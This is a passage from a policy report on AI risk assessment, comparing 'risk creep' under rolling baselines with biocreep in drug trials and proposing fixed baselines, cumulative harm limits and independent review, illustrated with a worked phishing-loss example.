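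Public notice helps because outsiders can challenge the decision, although they may not see the evidence behind it. The clause is less effective against risk creep. OpenAI decides what counts as a "meaningful" increase, and several increases too small to count individually could add up to a meaningful one.

Williams and colleagues suggest other reasons a company might hold back. It could lose public trust or become easier to sue if it recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and later weakened them. They compare this with the case of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill even if he had never worked there. Some courts would hold every mine liable anyway, because otherwise the worker could recover nothing. It isn't clear how courts would treat AI companies,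 but a developer can't assume that it would be an adequate defence to argue that the harm would have happened without it.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers have worried about a similar problem for decades. When a good treatment for a serious disease exists, giving some trial patients a placebo instead may be unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin. They may accept a small loss of effectiveness if the new drug is safer, cheaper or easier to take.

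If drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and drug C slightly worse than drug B, a chain of trials that compare each new drug with the previous one could end with the approval of a drug that works no better than a placebo. Researchers call this biocreep. It is the medical version of risk creep, with effectiveness falling instead of danger rising.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated 1,000 chains of drug trials for each combination of assumptions to see when bio-creep would happen. Each chain began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug, followed by ten trials that each compared a new drug with an approved one. A new drug was approved only if there was convincing evidence that it kept at least half of the earlier drug's effect.

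Biocreep was rare when each drug worked equally well from one trial to the next. At worst, 6% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug and 1% to the approval of a harmful one, and many combinations produced neither. When the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell steadily, from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, up to 16.3% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug and up to 4.9% to the approval of a harmful one. Larger trials also helped much less than they did when the drugs' effects stayed constant.

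The results were worst when researchers also ignored the uncertainty in the earlier drug's measured effect. Up to 48% of chains then led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and up to 36% led to the approval of a harmful one.

The assumption that a comparator's effect stays the same is poor for AI, because adaptation changes how much harm a model can do. In the phishing example, a developer that used the existing model's old figure of $6.0m could say that its next model, at $3.0m, was half as dangerous, when it would double today's harm of $1.5m. So assuming outdated defences can make a new model look too safe if the assumption enters the comparator's estimate, or too dangerous if it enters the new model's own.

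Everson-Stewart and Emerson found, reassuringly, that deliberate gaming made little difference to the rate of biocreep. The rate was nearly the same whether the existing drug was chosen for having the best measured effect or for making it easiest for a useless drug to win approval. A company that wanted to cheat would want to choose a weak drug that looks better than it is, but nobody knows a drug's true effect, so the company can't easily tell which one that is.

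This result may not apply to AI. A developer can test its rivals' public models before it chooses a comparator, so it may have a good idea which is the most dangerous.

### What happened in real trials

Members of Congress asked the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to look into non-inferiority trials. GAO's report, *New Drug Approval* (2010), covers 175 applications for new kinds of drug submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2002 and 2009. Forty-three included non-inferiority trials, and the FDA approved 18 mainly on that evidence. According to Karst's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010), GAO found no evidence of biocreep.

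Nine applications nevertheless contained badly designed non-inferiority trials, with faults including an unsuitable comparison drug and a miscalculated margin. The FDA had warned the companies about the problems before they applied and did not rely on those trials as primary evidence for approval. GAO also noted that the FDA had become stricter about when companies could use such trials and how it reviewed them.

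The drug record shows that a chain of comparisons can be safe when an outside body checks each one. It is less reassuring about AI, because developers mostly choose their own comparators and judge the results themselves.

Reviews of wider sets of trials are more mixed. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) searched for trials registered between 2000 and 2007 and obtained final results for 63 of the 74 that had finished. On average, the new treatments did slightly better than the old ones. Beryl and Vach therefore concluded that a general decline was not imminent, but warned that some trials could lead to worse treatments being approved.

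Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined how well the margins protect patients. They ran simulations using the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials, assuming that 69% of the new treatments were less effective than the standard. In the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being less effective. When they assumed that only half of the new treatments were less effective, the average chance fell to 36%.

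These two studies are compatible. Gladstone and Vach show that the margins would not filter out most inferior treatments if companies tested many of them, while Beryl and Vach suggest that companies mostly tested good ones. The margins are therefore a weak protection, because they work only when most of the treatments tested are good. The same rule would offer little protection for AI if developers kept making more dangerous models.

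Careless testing makes the problem worse. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial too insensitive to tell an effective drug from a useless one will usually fail to show that a new drug is better, but may easily "show" that the drug is no worse. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives a simple example in which 10% of patients take the other group's treatment, which can raise the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

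AI tests can fail in the same way. If testers lack the skill to bring out a new model's abilities, it will seem no more dangerous than the last one. People in a control group may also use AI despite the rules, as a few did in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. This problem could grow as AI becomes harder to avoid.

### Comparing back to placebo

One remedy for biocreep is to keep referring to the original placebo trials. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on how the comparison drug performed against placebo, not only on its result in a later trial against another drug. European regulators have also suggested adding a placebo group to non-inferiority trials where possible, though this is often unethical when patients would have to go without life-saving treatment.

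A pre-AI baseline plays the same role as a placebo in a drug trial, by showing what happens without AI. If a developer reports the rise in risk since 2023 as well as the rise since last month, readers can see how much risk has accumulated. Studies that withhold AI also raise fewer ethical problems than placebo trials, because going without a chatbot for a few weeks seldom puts volunteers in danger.

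The remedy depends on a good original measurement. In the simulations, chains that ended with an ineffective drug tended to begin with a placebo trial that overestimated the first drug's effect, which made all the later drugs look better than they were. Likewise, an assessor who overestimated the harm in the pre-AI world would underestimate how much harm every later model added.

### Medical devices and railways

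American law also allows chains of comparison for medical devices. Manufacturers can bring many devices to market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device may have reached the market the same way, so a long chain can separate a new device from any direct test of safety.

Devices that do go through clinical trials can face a similar problem. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart-treatment trials, found that trials of stents and implantable valves often used margins above 1.5, so they could tolerate more than one and a half times the older device's rate of bad outcomes. Two such steps in a row could in principle more than double the rate. The review warns of this cumulative decline, called biocreep, if manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one.

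The benefit used to justify a wide margin may also fail to appear. Engineers designed one kind of dissolving stent to reduce the need for blood-thinning drugs and the risk of late clots. In some trials, it was no worse than ordinary stents on early clots, but later experience showed that the expected benefits could be absent or even reversed. A developer that accepts extra risk because it expects a model to help defenders could be similarly mistaken, so it should check afterwards whether the model helped them.

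Comparison with the present can also improve safety, as under GAMAB, the "at least as good" principle used on European railways. Suppose the best signalling system allows ten accidents a decade. A new system that allows eight is acceptable, and once it becomes the state of the art, the next one can allow no more than eight. With each comparison, the accident rate can then only stay the same or fall.

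A railway company must match the best existing system, with no allowance for being slightly worse, but an AI developer may compare itself with a careless rival and add a little more risk each time. Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015) write in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* that drug researchers could also reduce biocreep, the gradual loss of efficacy when each new drug can be slightly worse than the last, by always comparing with the best available drug. But investigators don't have to do this and may see it as against their interests.

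Even the railway rule would not limit total risk from AI. New signalling usually replaces the old equipment on a line, so a safer system means fewer accidents. But a new AI model is added to those that already exist, and open models remain available indefinitely. If five models each had the same small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe, each would be as safe as the one before, but together they would carry almost five times the risk of one.

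### Gaming a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline can also be gamed. In the phishing example, a developer that wanted a small figure could compare today's harm with the city's harm before AI and report $0.5m instead of $1.25m, taking credit for every improvement since. Someone who wanted a large figure, such as a campaigner for strict rules or a company trying to make its model sound impressive, could report the frozen-defence estimate of $5.0m.

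Researchers can also skew a comparison through how they set up the control group. If they give the people without AI too little time, poor search tools or no reason to try hard, the AI group's advantage will look too large. If they let the control group use last year's chatbots and describe these as "existing tools", the advantage will look too small. A company could also run a trial with too few participants and present the lack of a clear difference as evidence of safety. Even the trial by Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a real benefit.

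Still, a developer has fewer opportunities to manipulate a fixed baseline. If it names the date, the defences and the tools before it tests any models, it can't change them when a result is inconvenient. With a rolling baseline, it has to make at least some of these choices again for each new model, often after seeing what that model can do. It could limit this freedom by committing in advance to a rule for choosing the comparator, such as using the model that most people use on the day of release.

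### Predicted or documented?

Deliberate gaming of AI baselines is so far a prediction. Williams and colleagues explain how developers could reach the wrong conclusion or lower their standards, but they give no example of a company knowingly choosing a lenient baseline to get a model released. Chen and Alaga also write about potential risks.

The rules have changed since 2023. Anthropic's first policy, from that year, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, the company replaced this with its broader clause about rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their own provisions in early 2025. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models, and none explained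 how it would carry out the three steps.

These changes gave companies more room to lower their protections, but they don't show that anyone acted in bad faith. Google DeepMind later removed its broadest sentence, and a company might sincerely believe that strict safeguards achieve little when a rival has none.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that developers choose their baselines fairly. GAO could identify badly chosen comparison drugs because FDA reviewers had examined the trials and recorded their objections. Outsiders seldom know which baselines an AI developer considered and rejected, so they may be unable to tell a self-serving choice from an honest one.

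Risk creep doesn't require dishonesty either. Ten careful companies could each release a model that adds 4%, describe it accurately and still together produce the 48% rise. The creep may also take time to show. In one set of simulated drug trials that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined closely, where drugs gradually lost their effect, 19 of 1,000 eleven-trial chains approved an ineffective drug. In those 19, the first such approval typically came at the ninth trial, after a long run of results with no sign of trouble.

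## How can an assessment count adaptation without losing sight of total risk?

An assessor can give society credit for its patches and screening without letting earlier increases in risk drop out of view. One workable assessment would have five parts:

1. The assessor chooses a fixed reference date, such as the end of 2022, and keeps it for every model.
2. The assessor assumes current defences, but credits each one only as far as evidence shows that people have it and that it works.
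3. The developer reports the change in risk since the fixed date beside the change since the last release.
4. A limit applies to the cumulative rise since the fixed date.
5. Someone other than the developer decides which defences count.

No published proposal appears to combine all five parts, so the combination is this report's own suggestion. Some of the parts resemble published ones. Anthropic already uses a fixed reference point for novel weapons. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to name their baseline, to be more open about what drives the risk, and to prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

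*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes how, in established risk management, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk it will accept, before it identifies or analyses any particular risk. The assessor here would likewise fix the date and the limit before anyone tests the model.

### Reporting both changes

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, recommend reporting the difference between a new AI system and each of several declared baselines, such as people working alone, the previous system, or no system. They had ordinary business decisions in mind, such as whether a language model should replace one of two people who score applications. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* makes a similar case about safeguards, arguing that test results from only before or only after a developer adds them can mislead readers.

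Applying this idea to dates is this report's own extension. If an assessment shows a large rise in risk since the fixed date but a small one since the last release, earlier models caused most of the rise. Withholding the new model would achieve little, and a regulator should look to better defences or safeguards across the industry. If the rise is small since the fixed date but large since the last release, defences had offset the risk added by earlier models, and the new model would reverse that progress.

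The developer would also list the defences it assumed, the burden they place on other people, and how long after the release people are likely to be without them. Neither change includes that burden, and both are too small if the developer measures harm only after a defence is in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, analysing the absolute risk that remains from each kind of threat after the company's mitigations. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. These commitments make it harder to hide a large total risk behind a small marginal one. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to report how far risk has risen since 2023, so a reader would have to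 work that out by comparing reports.

### Why coverage can matter more than the baseline

In the phishing example, the next model leads to 4,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $50,000. Suppose 1.5% of attempts succeed against companies with security keys and 5% against companies without them. If every company has keys, the yearly harm is:

*4,000 × 1.5% × $50,000 = $3.0m*

If companies that receive 60% of the attempts have keys, the average success rate is 2.9%:

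*60% × 1.5% + 40% × 5% = 2.9%*

The yearly harm is then $5.8m. The remaining figures in the table come from the same calculation for the existing model, using the success rates given earlier (1% with keys and 4% without). Harm before AI was $1.0m.

| Coverage | Harm today | Harm with the next model | Rise since before AI | Rise since the last release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5m | $3.0m | $2.0m | $1.5m |
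| 60% | $3.3m | $5.8m | $4.8m | $2.5m |
| None | $6.0m | $10.0m | $9.0m | $4.0m |

A developer that wrongly assumes full coverage reports a rise of $2.0m since before AI when the true figure is $4.8m, an error of $2.8m. Switching from the fixed baseline to the rolling one changes the result by less, $0.5m at full coverage and $2.3m at 60%. If two assessors disagree about the reference date but accept the same wrong coverage figure, the coverage error may therefore affect the result more than their choice of date.

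The table assumes that criminals can't tell which companies have keys. If they learn to avoid those companies and send 80% of their attempts to companies without keys, the success rate rises to 4.3% and the harm to $8.6m, even though the number of keys in use hasn't changed. Assessors therefore need to know which companies have keys and which companies attackers are likely to target, as well as how many keys the manufacturer has sold.

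### Evidence that people have adapted

Assessors could collect at least five kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Installation rates | How many machines or people have a defence | A plain count gives a hospital system and a spare laptop the same weight |
| Share of orders screened | How much of a trade passes through checks | Attackers may pick the suppliers that don't check |
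| Response times | How long people stay exposed after someone finds a weakness | An average hides the slowest organisations |
| Incident rates | How much harm still gets through | Reports fall if attackers lose interest or victims stop complaining |
| Repeated exercises | Whether a defence stops a realistic attack | Staff may learn to recognise the test |

Exercises are the most direct way to separate adaptation from AI progress, if testers change one thing at a time. Suppose testers use the same AI model every year to write phishing emails to staff at a random sample of companies. If 4% of the emails succeed in the first year and 2% in the third, the companies have become better defended, because the model writing the emails hasn't changed. The testers can then send emails written by the newest model to a second random group of staff at the same companies. If 3% of those succeed, the newer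 model has offset half of the improvement.

The old model's emails may become easy to recognise for reasons that wouldn't help against a real criminal, such as a familiar style. Testers could limit this by varying the stories and keeping some secret. They would also need to send enough emails to tell the success rates apart. With 400 to each group, they should expect about 20 successes at a 5% rate and six at 1.5%, which is usually a clear difference, but they would need many more to tell 2% from 1.5%.

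Most of this evidence isn't public yet, and company disclosures are a poor substitute. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify AI disclosures in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. About a quarter of the 2025 reports mentioned AI-related cybersecurity risk, often citing phishing or fraud.

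Jaworski and Sutton classed the risk disclosure in only 4.3% of the 2025 reports as substantive, meaning that it described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. That is roughly one in ten of the reports that mentioned AI risk. The figure slightly understates how many reports contained substantive passages, because each report was rated by its most common kind of passage, so one good paragraph among several vague ones would not count. Across the whole collection, seven reports disclosed a specific harm that AI had already caused. Companies may have suffered few such harms, failed to recognise them, or preferred not to publish them.

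Even a substantive disclosure may contain no information about how well a company is protected. In one of the study's examples, a company sets aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with the EU AI Act. That commitment is specific, but an assessor can't use it to estimate how many employees would fall for a cloned voice. The sharp rise in mentions of AI risk is therefore evidence that boards are paying attention to it, but not that their companies are safer. The study also leaves out public hospitals and volunteer software projects, where coverage is often weakest.

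Annual reports could still become useful. Jaworski and Sutton point out that the law requires them, boards are accountable for them, and their structure changes little from year to year. A regulator could ask companies to add a few numbers, such as the share of staff who use security keys and the median time taken to install a critical patch.

### A limit on the cumulative rise

Reporting a rise in risk doesn't stop it. Several published proposals include limits that a developer sets in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes categories of expected harm, each with responses that a company must choose before its systems reach that level. The synthesis applies such a limit to the total rise in risk since a fixed date, to try to prevent risk creep.

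Suppose a regulator decides that phishing losses may rise by at most $4.0m above their level before AI. The next model would push them up by $4.8m at 60% coverage, so it fails. It would have passed a limit of $3.0m per release, because it adds only $2.5m to today's harm. The developer could then:

- wait until coverage reaches about 72%, which would bring the rise just under $4.0m;
- pay for more companies to have keys, which would get there sooner;
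- strengthen its own safeguards enough to cut the number of attempts by about 14%.

The assessment rewards adaptation by allowing for a more capable model each time a company installs a key, but not when it only plans to. It also gives the developer a reason to help pay for other people's defences, which a rolling baseline does not.

The limit has to cover all developers together. If six companies could each raise losses by $4.0m, the total could rise by $24m. But a shared limit is unfair to the company whose release happens to exceed it, because that company bears the whole burden even if its rivals used up most of the limit. A regulator could give each company a share, or could require every company to strengthen its safeguards once the total gets close to the limit. One company can't do either alone. Anthropic similarly separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry,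 which it says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

If risk is already over the limit, blocking the next release wouldn't bring it down, so a regulator would need other measures ready, such as funding for defences. Chen and Alaga's recommendation to prepare to reduce aggregate risk is most useful in this situation.

Each type of harm would also need its own limit. Otherwise a fall in phishing losses could offset a rise in the chance of a pandemic. A fixed limit also lets developers add enough risk to cancel out any improvement in society's defences, including improvements made for unrelated reasons. If better locks and policing halved burglary, few people would think makers of burglary tools were entitled to raise it back to its old level. A regulator could respond by lowering the limit as defences improve, as the railway principle GAMAB does. That would protect the public's gains,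 but would sometimes block a model whose benefits outweigh its harm. Measurement can't settle the choice between a fixed and a falling limit, because it depends on who should enjoy the benefits of safety.

### Who decides which defences count

Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review if its Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements.

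These rules give the reviewers real independence but no veto. Anthropic selects them with the trust's approval, and the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it.

Under the fifth part of the synthesis, a regulator or a national AI institute would decide how much protection developers can assume from each defence. It would publish a list of defences, with the coverage and effectiveness that every developer must use. For example, it might set the coverage of security keys at 60% until a new survey shows more. Developers could then no longer reach different results by making different assumptions about the same defence, or choose their assumptions after seeing what their models can do.

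The safeguard information that the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to share would help such a body compare models. The Forum also says that companies can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires public discussion and suitable institutions.

An official body could get the list wrong too. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed might credit defences too generously, and an agency that fears blame might credit almost none. The body should publish its methods, give each entry an expiry date, and let developers and critics submit evidence against any entry.

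### What the European Union's code allows

The European Union's code is the closest thing to official rules on comparing models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its safety and security chapter, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

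The code treats comparisons differently depending on their purpose. A model is exempt from the requirements for security against theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A model that equals the best open model doesn't qualify. The baseline is a rolling one, because more models become exempt each time someone publishes a stronger open model.

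A second rule mainly reduces outside scrutiny of models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A developer that meets the criteria does not have to give independent evaluators free access after release, and according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* it need not publish summaries of its safety documents. It must give the EU's AI Office a justification for the comparison. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the comparison rests on benchmark results and features such as the model's architecture, and that developers typically have this information only about their own models. A company would therefore struggle to use the rule to compare its model with a rival's closed one.

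Neither rule says that a risk is acceptable because another model already poses it. Before going ahead, the developer must determine that each systemic risk from its model, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. But companies write their own acceptance criteria, so a company could try to include a comparison with rivals and defend it to the AI Office. Some of the uncertainty that Williams and colleagues noticed about safety measures therefore remains.

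The code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty about capabilities, tests and the developer's own mitigations. It doesn't mention that hospitals might install patches late or that DNA suppliers might stop screening, but an assessor could extend the margin to cover such failures. Developers must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and this requirement would apply to adaptation without any change. In the phishing example, a developer could write that its justification would no longer hold if coverage dropped below 72%.

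The code doesn't include a cumulative limit, however. It asks about the risks "stemming from the model", which leaves room for risk creep.

### Cost, secrecy and doubtful numbers

Much of this work can be shared or done only once, which limits the cost to developers, even those that release a model every few months. The pre-AI figure needs revising only when better evidence turns up, and one survey of coverage can serve every developer. A random sample of 400 companies would usually estimate the share with security keys to within about five percentage points. In the phishing example, if companies receive similar numbers of attempts, the error in estimated yearly harm would then be about $0.35m, compared with $2.8m from assuming full coverage. The European code already lets developers reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Laboratory trials cost far more than surveys,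 so it would make sense to repeat them only when a model's abilities or an important defence has changed substantially.

Secrecy is a harder problem because, as with DNA screening, publishing who is unprotected would help attackers. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. The public might learn that 60% of orders go through adequate screening, while a regulator sees the names of the suppliers. This protects the details, but the public has to trust the regulator's reading of them. A second auditor with the same access would reduce that problem but not remove it.

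The most serious objection is that the numbers may be too poor to support a limit. Chen and colleagues argue that absolute risk thresholds are rarely workable and that evaluators should focus on differences. Jackson and colleagues note that the European code requires "state of the art" risk modelling, although experts don't agree on what that is.

A limit on the rise in harm since a fixed date is also a limit on a difference, which partly answers the objection. An assessor can sometimes estimate how much harm has changed without knowing its full size. For instance, if victims report half of all phishing losses every year, the reported rise is half the true one, but the percentage rise is correct. This works only while the reporting rate stays the same, and it doesn't show whether the original level was tolerable. Chen and colleagues assume that an existing process carries acceptable risk,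 which may be reasonable for scoring applications but is a poor assumption about pandemics.

Assessors can also report a range and decide in advance how to act on it. If coverage is between 50% and 80%, the rise since before AI is between $3.4m and $5.5m, so it could be above or below the $4.0m limit. Under a cautious rule, the developer would have to wait or strengthen its safeguards until better evidence brought the whole range below the limit, which gives it a reason to pay for the survey.

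No survey will produce a range this narrow for catastrophes that have never happened. A regulator could instead use the European code's risk tiers, which developers must define by what a model can do and may define without estimating harm. The regulator could fix the tiers at a given date and relax the response to a tier only after outside tests had shown that a particular defence stops the relevant attack. This rule would undercount slow or partial adaptation, but it wouldn't require anyone to guess the probability of a pandemic.
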